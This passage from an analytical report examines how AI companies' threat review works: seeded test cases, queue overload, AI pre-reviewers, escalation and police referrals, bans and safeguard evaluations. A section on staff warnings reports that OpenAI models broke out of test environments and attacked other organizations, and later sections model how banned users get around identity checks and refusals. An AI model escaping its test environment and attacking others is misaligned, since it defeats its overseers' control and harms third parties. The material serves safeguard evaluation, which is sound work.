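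Seeded cases raise the number of targets people see, so they might reduce misses as well as measure them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 students searching for a letter T among Ls. A tenth of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among them, each with a T and feedback afterward, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

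In a second experiment, however, the benefit was narrow. The 160 students looked for either of two letters, and when all the extra displays contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. A company that plants only explicit threats might therefore make its reviewers better at catching explicit threats but no better at noticing the fired man's questions about closing time and the guard.

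A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students. With the extra displays, the share of targets that students missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. The share that they looked at but failed to recognize did not change significantly. This fits poorly with the finding that rarity mainly shifts the criterion, and the mechanism is still unresolved. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, that people's attention drifts when they find nothing. If that is right, shorter shifts would help reviewers more than reminders about the threshold. A company could start to test this by comparing the miss rate in the first and last hours of a shift.

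The time reviewers spend on planted cases could also go to other uses, such as a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested these two options at the same workload. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. The planted images led people to report more real targets but also more false ones, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Only 13 people did the first reading under both arrangements in each experiment, so the study could have missed a modest gain. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

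These experiments showed people targets far more often than a working queue would. The plan for a violent-threat queue seeds 60 cases in 12 weeks among some 33,600 real ones, which would barely change how often reviewers see a threat. That keeps the test from altering what it measures, but it won't make reviewers more attentive. If 1% of the 400 daily cases are real threats, raising the share to 10% would take 40 planted threats a day. At ten minutes a case, the resulting 440 cases would take over 73 hours a day, and the reviewers have 70.

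A cheaper remedy may be to ask reviewers a different question. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues review, people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. It returned when other researchers added a yes-or-no decision about the chosen item. A company could ask each reviewer to pick the most worrying conversation out of every ten and send it to a second reviewer. The second reviewer would still have to answer yes or no, but would see ten times as many threats per hour if the first reviewers had chosen well.

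### What does a perfect score prove?

Suppose all 60 seeded cases need action and reviewers catch every one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^60. That chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so at 95% confidence the team can rule out only miss rates above about 5%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit. A two-sided interval, like those given earlier for small samples, would put the limit at 6%. At a company with 500 serious cases a year, a 5% miss rate would mean 25 missed cases a year.

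The rule applies only to cases that could have been missed. In the plan for the violent-threat queue, 20 of the 60 cases were harmless scenes by "novelists", so only 40 count and the limit rises to about 7%. For the 20 slow-building cases alone, it is about 14%. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the testers would need 299 cases with no misses. Sixty versions of one story would provide much less information, as with CCDH's 20 reports from one account, and so would 60 cases that all went to the best reviewer.

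Scores for individual reviewers are even less reliable, because each reviewer in the plan sees only about six seeded cases. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 10% has a 47% chance of missing at least one. Airports can judge individuals because their software produces far more tests. At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the software projected each threat image an average of 376 times in a year.

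### When the queue overloads

The simplest model of a queue has one server, which can stand for a whole review team. Items arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour, and the team can handle μ an hour. If λ is below μ, the mean time from an item's arrival to the decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. For a team that can handle 100 items an hour, the formula gives these results:

| Arrivals per hour | Mean time to a decision | One item in 20 takes longer than |
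|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 99 | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 120 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 20 items an hour | No stable figure |

Going from 80 arrivals to 99 adds less than a quarter to the work but multiplies the delay by 20, because reviewers can't save idle time for the next busy spell. With a lot of spare capacity, they soon catch up after a busy spell, but with very little, the next one begins before they have finished with the last. If reviewers are idle for a fifth of the day, that spare time may be what keeps delays short.

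At 120 arrivals an hour, the backlog reaches 480 items in a day. If arrivals then fall to 80 an hour, the team clears 20 backlogged items an hour and needs another full day to catch up. If arrivals fall only to 95, catching up takes four days.

Reading more carefully also reduces capacity. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, students took about 8% longer to decide that no target was present with the extra displays. If a review team slowed down by that much, its capacity would drop from 100 items an hour to about 92, and 95 arrivals an hour would overload it. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, the same decision took 22.8 seconds with planted images and 13.5 seconds without them. A company that wants fewer misses may have to hire more reviewers to keep waiting times the same.

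In real queues, unlike in the model, reviewers take breaks and work shifts, and arrivals vary with the time of day. Most importantly, reviewers speed up under pressure, so a backlog may stay short because they are skimming. A dashboard that shows only waiting times would then show improvement as reviewers read less carefully.

### Surges and false reports

Flags can surge for innocent reasons, such as a widely discussed violent film or a classifier update that flags too much. People can also cause a surge deliberately by coordinating large numbers of false reports. In either case, after 24 hours at 120 arrivals an hour, a new urgent item has 480 others ahead of it. If reviewers take items in order, it waits almost five hours.

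Putting urgent items first greatly reduces their delay. If 5% of items carry an urgent label and reviewers always take these next, the model gives a mean time of little more than a minute for urgent items even at 120 arrivals an hour, because only six of those arrivals are urgent. The entire delay falls on the other items.

This protection fails if triage labels the fired man's conversation "possible violence, medium", because it then waits in the part of the queue that is growing. It also fails if items labeled urgent arrive faster than the team can handle them, which could happen if anyone can get that label by choosing a category on a form. A company can reduce the risk by combining reports about the same conversation into one item, and by not letting the number of reports alone decide the priority. But a reviewer who dismisses the combined item also dismisses any report in it that contained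 new information.

### How to run a load test

A load test measures how delays and misses change as the workload increases. Flooding the live queue would delay real cases, so the company should set up a separate copy that uses the same software. It should assign a few reviewers to the copy for several days while reserve staff cover their usual work. The testers then send invented conversations to the copy at 80%, 95% and 120% of the rate these reviewers can handle.

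Each load level needs its own seeded cases, equal in difficulty to those at the other levels. If the true miss rate rises from 10% at the lowest load to 30% at the highest, the testers need about 60 cases at each level to have a good chance of detecting the change. They record the decision time for each case, the miss and false-alarm rates, and how long the group takes to recover after arrivals fall. A separate trial should add a burst of identical false reports to test whether the software combines them and whether a seeded urgent case still reaches the front of the queue.

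These reviewers know they are being tested, so the measured miss rate is a best case. The company can check that rate against the few seeded cases in the live queue, comparing those that happened to arrive in busy weeks with those that arrived in quiet weeks. It can test the software separately by sending harmless dummy items through the classifiers and triage and deleting them before they reach a person.

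### How large is OpenAI's review team?

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and "cannot keep up with the disturbing content". If the description is accurate, the team fits the bottom row of the queue table, where delay keeps growing until someone adds staff, drops cases or flags fewer of them.

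A "tiny" review team could be five people or fifty, but its size matters less than how it compares with the workload. Suppose a service handles 500 million conversations a day and its software flags one in 100,000. Reviewing those 5,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take 833 hours, or a full day's work for about 120 people. A team of 20 could review only a sixth of them. If the software flagged one in 600,000 instead, the team could keep up, but users would be no safer.

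OpenAI has many more people reading chats to improve its models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked internal documents to show that these people read users' prompts, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, put the number of contractors hired for this in the hundreds. They don't do safety review, so they shouldn't be counted in the review team's capacity. But one of them could be the first person to read a threat, so a red team could put a seeded case in their work to see whether they have any way to pass it on.

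A queue can also be short because nobody is looking for a particular kind of problem. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigations team was at that time looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Reviewers could have judged every case they received correctly while those conversations went unread.

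OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that work in real time. For human review, the useful figures would be the number of items per day, the staff hours available and the time within which reviewers decide 95% of urgent cases.

### Why do reviewers disagree?

Two competent reviewers can read the same conversation and reach opposite decisions, and how often they do depends heavily on the question. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, airport screeners with the same training judged the same images. Their agreement, measured by a reliability score out of 1, was 0.85 on whether a threat was in an implausible place, 0.26 on whether its color looked wrong, and 0.04 on whether it looked distorted. By analogy, reviewers would probably agree more often on "Does the user name a victim?" than on "Is the risk credible?"

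The percentage of cases on which reviewers agree can hide disagreement about rare cases. If two reviewers read the same 100 conversations and each escalates ten, but only five of these are the same, they agree on 90 of the 100. Yet when one escalates a conversation, there is only a 50% chance that the other does too. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, which here is 82%. The reviewers' kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

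A company can measure this by giving the same seeded cases to several reviewers. If the reviewers split at random, a second reader will catch some of what the first one missed. If they all miss the same case, the rule or the evidence on their screens is probably at fault. Research on whether a second reader helps is mixed. Chen and Howe cite experiments in which the second searcher tended to miss what the first had missed. Becker and colleagues mention one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

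Reviewers can also agree because they share automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. To measure it, the control team can label each seeded case "high risk" for half the reviewers and "low risk" for the other half. If reviewers escalate 80% of the cases under the first label and 50% under the second, the label accounts for the 30-point difference. Some influence is reasonable, because the software's label carries information. It becomes a problem if reviewers dismiss an obvious threat because it is labeled "low risk". One remedy is to hide the label until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion.

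Reviewers can also trust the software too little, as happened with the South African ads, according to TikTok. If a test looked only for automation bias, a moderator overriding a correct flag would count as a good sign.

### Can an AI reviewer clear the queue?

An AI model that reads each flagged conversation first could shorten the queue a lot. Suppose it closes 320 of the 400 daily cases in the violent-threat queue and passes 80 to people. Even if these are harder and take 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 27 hours of work a day instead of 67. If four of the 400 cases are real threats and the model passes on nine in ten of them, the share of threats in the human queue also rises from 1% to 4.5%, which should make reviewers less reluctant to call a case a real threat.

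On these figures, the model wrongly closes one threat every two and a half days, or about 146 a year, and no person reads them. Checking a random sample of closed cases is a slow way to find these errors. Only one closed case in 800 is a threat, so somebody who checks 20 a day will come across one every 40 days on average, and may well miss it because threats are so rare.

Seeded cases work much better when the reviewer is a model, because testers can run thousands of them overnight without reviewer fatigue or taking time away from real users. If the model catches all of 3,000 independent cases, testers can rule out a miss rate above about 0.1%. The hard part is making the cases independent, because 3,000 rewordings of ten stories mostly test how the model handles those ten.

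An average quality score can hide serious errors. OpenAI tested the "safety summaries" that give ChatGPT context from sensitive conversations, and reported average scores of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. An AI reviewer that relied on similar summaries would inherit their errors. The factuality average could mean that nearly every summary had a small flaw, or that five in six were perfect and the sixth was badly wrong. The second possibility is far more dangerous for a reviewer, especially if the bad summaries leave out the one message that mattered.

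An AI reviewer may also miss the same threats as the software that flags conversations, particularly if the same company trained both on the same past decisions. If reviewers used to dismiss slow-building threats, both systems could have learned to do so. To check, the control team can place seeded threats directly in the queue, including some that the flagging software rates as harmless. Suppose the AI reviewer misses 2% of the threats that the software rated as dangerous and 40% of those it rated as harmless. The AI reviewer is then mostly repeating the software's judgment, so it saves time but gives little protection against the software's mistakes. Human reviewers should get the same cases, since slow-building threats may be hard for everyone. If people miss 35% of the threats rated as harmless, replacing the AI with more staff would gain very little, and the company would do better to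 show both human and AI reviewers more of the user's history.

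## Do serious cases reach someone who can act?

Some serious cases stall between a worried reviewer and the person who can call the police. Others reach that person, who decides not to call. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the police hear nothing in either case. In an escalation test, testers follow invented cases through the organization to find out. The test can also show whether staff escalate cases they should have closed.

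### Changing one fact at a time

The testers write one story at several levels of seriousness. At the lowest level, a fired man calls his former supervisor an idiot. In the middle version, he says he thinks about hurting people at the office. In the most serious one, he names the supervisor, says he owns a gun and mentions Friday. Comparing reviewers' responses shows roughly how serious a case must be before they escalate it, but not which fact led them to do so, because several facts change between versions. So the testers also change one fact at a time in the middle version.

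| Fact | Middle version | Changed version | What the change should affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "People at the office" | The supervisor, by name | Whether reviewers escalate, and whom the police could warn |
| Means | None mentioned | He owns a gun | Whether reviewers escalate |
| Timing | "One of these days" | Friday | How fast everyone has to decide |
| Age | 34 | 15 | Who else hears about it, such as a parent |
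| Country | Canada | Brazil | Which police force gets the case, and by what route |

The user's country should not affect how seriously reviewers take a threat. If they escalate the same threat 60% of the time when the user is in Canada and 30% of the time when the user is in Brazil, people in Brazil are getting less protection, perhaps because nobody on the shift knows whom to call there.

A reviewer who reads two versions of one story will recognize it, so each reviewer gets only one version of each story, chosen at random. Detecting a rise in the escalation rate from 30% to 70% takes about 25 readings of each version. The six versions (the original and five variants) therefore need 150 readings, or 15 stories for each of ten reviewers.

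Testers who add one fact at a time can miss combinations that reviewers require. If reviewers act only when they see both a target and a date, adding just one of them to the middle version changes nothing. Testers can catch this by also starting from the most serious version and removing one fact at a time. If reviewers escalate the full version every time but stop escalating it when the date is removed, they are treating a date as a requirement, even if the written rule doesn't require one.

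Testers can also write the same threat against an executive and against an ex-girlfriend, and compare how long each takes to reach someone who can make a referral. Employees anywhere would probably react quickly to a threat against their boss. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, one of them after a user allegedly threatened its chief executive, and that the company has published no threshold for such reports. Nothing suggests that Anthropic handled that threat improperly.

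### What the next person sees

For every hand-off, the testers record who received the case and when, what that person saw, and what they recommended. They need the time for each stage as well as the total, since a case that took six hours may have spent five of them waiting for one signature.

To measure what summaries leave out, the testers list ten important facts from the original conversation, five worrying and five reassuring. Suppose the reviewer's note includes eight of them, the investigator's recommendation six and the message to the police four. If all four are worrying, the police will think the man more dangerous than the conversation suggests. The testers can also give the final summary to several experts and the full conversation to several others. If the two groups regularly reach different decisions, the summary has left out something important to the decision.

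Rijo describes a criminal case in Brazil against a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The lawyer has an interest in saying so, and the messages may be damning on their own. But if the lawyer is right, investigators could not see whether the farmer had proposed a plan or was responding to something the chatbot had written. In a test, the control team can open the file the company would have sent and check whether it includes the chatbot's replies.

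### Who can overrule whom?

According to The Wall Street Journal's first report on Tumbler Ridge, *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), some employees saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police, but "OpenAI leaders ultimately decided not to contact authorities." Summaries of the report disagreed about who made that decision, and the report itself relies largely on unnamed insiders. A later Journal report described a wider disagreement. At one meeting, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, staff pushed to alert the authorities more often than the 15 to 30 times a year that was then typical, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

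Neither report proves that the leaders shouldn't have made the final decisions. People who read violent conversations all day may overestimate the danger, and somebody has to consider the interests of users who have done nothing wrong. But testers can examine how recommendations get overruled. For each reversal, they can record whether the person who made it read the conversation or only the summary, whether that person wrote down a reason, and whether the reviewer could take the case to anyone else.

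Testers should count how often senior staff overturn recommendations to call the police and how often they overturn recommendations not to. Suppose senior staff reject 12 of 20 recommendations to call. They may be too reluctant, or the investigators may be too alarmed. If the testers also send up 20 equally serious cases in which the investigator recommended against calling, and senior staff accept all 20 recommendations, it becomes more likely that senior staff are too reluctant.

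### When nobody answers

Most referral procedures depend on an approver, who may be asleep or on a plane. In a live drill, the control team arranges for the approver to be unreachable on a Friday evening and watches what the staff do. The staff may not know who the deputy is, or the deputy may have the authority to approve a referral but no access to the conversation.

If the approver and the deputy are each independently unreachable 10% of the time, both are unreachable only 1% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because holidays and network failures affect both at once. If an unanswered case moves to the next person after 20 minutes, trying three people takes an hour at most. The company also has to decide in advance whether to wait or refer the case if all three fail to answer, weighing the user's privacy against the possible victim's safety. Without a rule, a junior reviewer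 has to choose between exceeding their authority and doing nothing.

The outside contact may not answer either. After Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. To test such a link safely, the control team can redirect the referral to its own phone line and mailbox and leave both unanswered. Some staff will notice the silence and try another route, while others may mark the case "referred" and close it. The company needs to record when a referral was received as well as when it was sent, especially when a case passes through two agencies, as the Brazilian one did.

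A police officer may also call back with a question. Companies already need a route for urgent calls from the authorities, and OpenAI counted 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. A police liaison who has agreed to take part could call about a seeded case at three in the morning and measure how long it takes to reach someone who knows the case.

### A hundred threats among 100 million users

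Even a path without delays can carry mostly false alarms, because real threats are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom pose a real threat. Its software catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers keep 80% of the real threats they see and 1% of the false alarms. The last row adds an investigator who keeps 90% of the remaining real threats and 5% of the remaining false alarms.

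| After this stage | Real threats left | False alarms left | Share that are real | Real threats missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 90 | About 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 10 |
| Review | 72 | About 1,000 | 1 in 15 | 28 |
| Investigation | 65 | 50 | More than half | 35 |

Each stage that flags a case multiplies the odds that the case is real by the stage's catch rate divided by its false-alarm rate. The odds start at one to a million. The software multiplies them by 0.9/0.001, or 900, and the reviewers by 0.8/0.01, or 80, which brings them to about 1 to 14. The investigator multiplies them by another 18. The reviewers' rates apply to cases the software has already flagged. Reviewers who only react to the same words as the software would have much worse rates.

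In this example, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more threats. If the software caught all 100 threats, the number of real threats left after review would rise from 72 to 80, still among about 1,000 false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of users instead of 0.1%, review would leave 72 real threats and only 100 false alarms. That would also save reviewers a lot of work, because 100,000 flags at ten minutes each take nearly 17,000 hours, or a year's work for about ten people.

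The least certain number is the 100 real threats, because nobody knows how many chatbot users will go on to attack someone. If there were only ten, about one in 140 of the cases left after review would be a real threat.

### How many wrong referrals are worth one right one?

Suppose the company has no investigator and must decide whether to refer all 1,072 cases that survive review. It would alert the police to 72 real threats and to 1,000 people who would have hurt nobody. A referral does more good than harm on average if

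p > C / (B + C)

where p is the chance that the threat is real, B is the average harm that a referral prevents if it is, and C is the harm that a referral does if it isn't. Suppose an attack is as bad as 1,000 wrongful police visits, and the police can prevent one attack in ten when they get a warning. B is then 100 visits and C is one, so the company should refer any case with more than about a 1% chance of being real. These cases have a 6.7% chance on average, well above the line. But if the police can prevent only one attack in 200, B falls to five and the line rises to about 17%. The same referrals would then do more harm than good.

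So a company can't set a sensible threshold without some idea of what the police will do. C also varies, because a wrongful referral may lead to anything from a polite conversation at the door to weeks in custody. Some of the 1,072 cases are more likely to be real than others, so a company can refer the most worrying and keep watching the rest.

The police sometimes have information that changes how serious a case looks. The Wall Street Journal reported that officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A referral that looked weak to OpenAI might have looked stronger to officers who knew this history. This is a good argument for a lower referral threshold, although officers who already knew someone might also have seen nothing new in the report.

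The arithmetic so far leaves out privacy. In the example, strangers read the conversations of 100,000 harmless users, whether or not the police hear about them. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police contact causes people and their families. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* described users as incensed after the company disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report some of them. If dangerous users respond by keeping quiet, referrals become less accurate. If half of the 100 users who pose real threats stopped confiding in the chatbot, reviewers would refer 36 of them along with the same 1,000 false alarms, so about one referral in 29 would involve a real threat.

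### OpenAI's new criteria

When OpenAI dropped its requirement of "credible and imminent planning", it mainly changed what counts as evidence. Under the standard it published in April, the risk must still be imminent and credible, but investigators can now infer it from a conversation that contains no plan.

In the example above, a looser rule might lead reviewers to keep 90% of the real threats and 3% of the false ones. They would then pass on 81 real threats instead of 72, and 3,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, which is about 222 more false alarms for each additional real threat. The mental health and behavioral experts whom OpenAI brought in might do better, by recognizing more of the real threats without suspecting more harmless users. In that case, the reviewers would pass on 81 real threats and still only 1,000 false alarms.

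OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the 15 to 30 a year that the Journal reported. Better judgment alone is unlikely to explain the increase. A looser threshold is a more likely explanation, though more users and more sensitive software would also raise the count.

The number of referrals doesn't measure accuracy. Two companies could each truthfully report 200 referrals, even if the first referred 150 dangerous users and missed ten others, while the second referred ten and missed 300. Telling them apart requires knowing what share of the referrals concerned real threats and what share of the real threats led to a referral.

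OpenAI wrote that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and, according to Rijo, supported this with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases that the company picked from more than 200 can show that referrals sometimes lead to police action, but not how often. An arrest is also weaker evidence when the case was obvious. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend, which almost any threshold would have covered.

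A better check would be to take 50 referrals at random and ask the police six months later what they found. Outside experts would also reread a random sample of the cases that investigators closed without a referral. The results would still be imperfect. The police may not share what they know, and a man who never attacks anyone may have been harmless or may have changed his mind after a police visit. OpenAI's planned safety reports could include such a study, but Rijo notes that the company has not even committed to publishing referrals by country.

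OpenAI is also adding a response that needs no reviewer. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Like a ban, either step cuts off messages that an investigator might need, so testers should check whether a person reads the conversation afterward.

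### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

A threshold that requires imminent harm works badly for some of the most dangerous requests. Since the summer of 2025, hundreds of users have asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons, according to *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, The Decoder's summary of another Wall Street Journal report. Some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities.

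Many of these users were probably curious, writing fiction or testing the safeguards. Few would have mentioned a victim or a date, so hardly any would have met a test of imminence. But the possible harm is far greater than in most threats of violence, so B in the formula is larger and a much smaller chance of real intent could justify a referral. Workload is a weak objection, since there were hundreds of these accounts rather than 100,000. A more serious objection is that a local police officer can do little with a report that somebody asked about a toxin, so a specialist agency might be a better recipient.

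An escalation test could include a student's homework question, a persistent request for a poison with no stated purpose, and the same request from someone who resents a relative. The testers would record whether anyone with training in biology saw each case, and whether anyone considered a referral before a suspension closed it. Referral matters because suspending an account doesn't take back instructions the user has already received.

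### When staff warn executives

Employees who see a danger in their company's work also need an escalation path. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (September 29, 2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives because they feared OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

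OpenAI executives answered the employees, despite the headline's claim that the company "ignored" them. The warning reached people who had the power to act on it but rejected it, so another reporting channel would not have helped.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) relays OpenAI's reply, in which spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every report seriously, has dedicated internal channels for safety concerns and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers report. He also acknowledged that it needs to improve faster. Two employees disagreed, saying that the company had dismissed months of concerns about testing or acted on them very slowly.

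One outside report also contradicts the claim of immediate action. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose ChatGPT users' private conversations on a compromised device. His report to the bug bounty program made no progress until he contacted people he knew at OpenAI and its security chief, Dane Stuckey. Engineers then fixed the flaw. Anyone testing an official channel should therefore avoid using personal contacts, which can make a broken channel appear to work.

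Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and had taken them to top leaders and the board, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). One of them said that an executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August 2026. This came a month after the attack on Hugging Face, which may have done more to prompt the move than years of warnings. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said its recent actions showed the security program "identifying risks and responding decisively". Her view has some support, since 杨 reports that OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of its own researchers' safety concerns.

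Hindsight can mislead here as it can with threats. If employees send executives 100 warnings a year and two of those employees foresee a disaster, stopping work for every warning would be very disruptive. But the two employees were worried about monitoring, and extra monitoring is much less disruptive than stopping. As with referrals, a minor precaution is worth taking even when the warning is probably wrong.

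A board member could test this path by choosing 20 past warnings at random and tracing each one to a decision, a written reason and a reply to the sender. But that sample would miss concerns that staff never reported. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three former employees believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Whoever is right, some of their colleagues may now hesitate to write to an executive. The board member could also use an anonymous survey to ask staff whether they had kept a serious concern to themselves in the past year, and why. If 30 out of 100 say yes, even a perfect record on the 20 warnings would be weak evidence that executives hear about the dangers their staff see.

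## How well do bans, identity checks and appeals work?

For most users who break an AI company's rules, the pipeline ends with a closed account rather than a call to the police. Outsiders can't tell how well these bans work. Anthropic, for example, publishes how many accounts it bans, but not how many banned users come back or how many bans were mistakes. Other fields have better measurements, and the results are discouraging. US government investigators have repeatedly obtained subsidized health insurance for people who don't exist, and researchers who tried to take over phone numbers through customer service succeeded about four times in five.

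### System, access and maintenance safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the measures that protect an AI system from misuse into three types. System safeguards, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a poison, stop people who can already use the system from getting harmful behavior out of it. Access safeguards, such as bans and identity checks, keep dangerous people from using it at all. Maintenance safeguards, such as bug bounties, keep the other measures effective over time.

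*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, notes that today's evaluations largely focus on the model and don't cover access controls or monitoring after release.

AISI wants developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve and against whom. This is particularly important for bans, because a ban that stops a bored teenager may hardly slow down an adult with money and patience. A company can't tell whether its bans work until it has decided whom they are meant to stop.

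Appeals don't fit any of the three types, because an appeal protects the user from the safeguard. A company could therefore have good evidence for all three and still not know how many innocent people it had banned.

### A separate test for bans

Testing bans and system safeguards together is awkward. If a company keeps banning its testers, they spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for weaknesses in the model, and the results vary a lot from one tester to the next. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this, but it describes a hypothetical developer and reports no test results. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several possible paths.

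The threat in the example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. In the main evaluation, testers try to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests written by experts. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them and adds time to their record instead. Testers' bonuses depend on getting many answers in little time, so they still have a reason to avoid bans.

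The ban evaluation determines how much time to add. Another group of testers measures how long it takes to get past the developer's identity checks and regain access after a ban. The testers can't try illegal methods, so experts estimate how much difference those would make. Clymer and colleagues write that the developer has to run this evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, because a trade in stolen identities can grow while the checks stay the same.

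The developer then combines the two results in one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | The number of harmful requests the assistant has answered for the user so far |
| Q | The number of such requests a novice would get through per day if the assistant had no safeguards |
| r/Q | The number of days those requests take without safeguards |
| E(r) | The extra days the user spends getting around safeguards to have r requests answered, which vary from person to person |
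| p_pre(t) | The chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work with an unprotected assistant |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguards in place |

The equation means that safeguards don't change the chance of success for a user who has r answers, but they add E(r) days to the time it takes to get those answers.

Suppose an attack requires 60 answers and a novice would get through two requests a day. With an unprotected assistant, the work takes 30 days and gives the novice a 10% chance of success. In the main evaluation, testers need 18 extra days to get past the model's refusals and filters, and the developer would have banned them four times. In the ban evaluation, returning after a ban takes three days, so the four bans add 12 days. The total delay, E(60), is therefore 30 days, and the novice needs 60 days instead of 30 to reach the same 10% chance.

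To turn this delay into an estimate of risk, the developer needs to know how long people keep trying. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f_T(t) describes how the time people are willing to spend is distributed. Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt. Of these, 50 would keep going for at least 30 days, 30 for at least 48 days and 20 for at least 60 days. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that nobody succeeds without all 60 answers and that the chance stays at 10% afterward. With no safeguards, five attacks a year succeed. Refusals and filters alone reduce this to three, and adding the bans reduces it to two.

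The last step is to subtract the attacks that would happen without any AI. If one of the 100 people would have succeeded anyway, the protected assistant is responsible for one additional attack a year. Clymer and colleagues call this difference the uplift. (Their printed formula for the risk without an assistant contains p_pre, apparently by mistake for the chance of success with no assistant.)

### Does delay deter?

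In this example the bans prevent one attack a year, but only because a third of the people who would have lasted 48 days give up before day 60. If the 100 people are more persistent, so that 50 last 30 days, 49 last 48 days and 48 last 60 days, the same four bans prevent one attack every ten years. The test results are the same in both cases. Only f_T(t) differs, and the developer gets it by asking experts for their judgment.

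Delay is most likely to deter people whose plans need months of work and many answers from the chatbot. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The argument also barely applies to users who would be dangerous without the chatbot's help. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, who returned to ChatGPT on a second account, killed eight people about eight months after her ban, so a 12-day delay would hardly have mattered.

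The equation also counts time spent getting back in as time lost from the project. A banned user can read, buy equipment or ask another company's chatbot while waiting. If all 12 days overlap with other useful work, E(60) is 18 days and the bans add no delay. A user who expects to lose accounts can also prepare for it, so testers in the ban evaluation should be free to prepare before their first ban, or the evaluation will overestimate the delay.

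Another assumption is that attempts are independent. If one person publishes an easy way past the safeguards, E(r) falls for everybody at once. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release, with a promise to correct dangerous deployments within a month.

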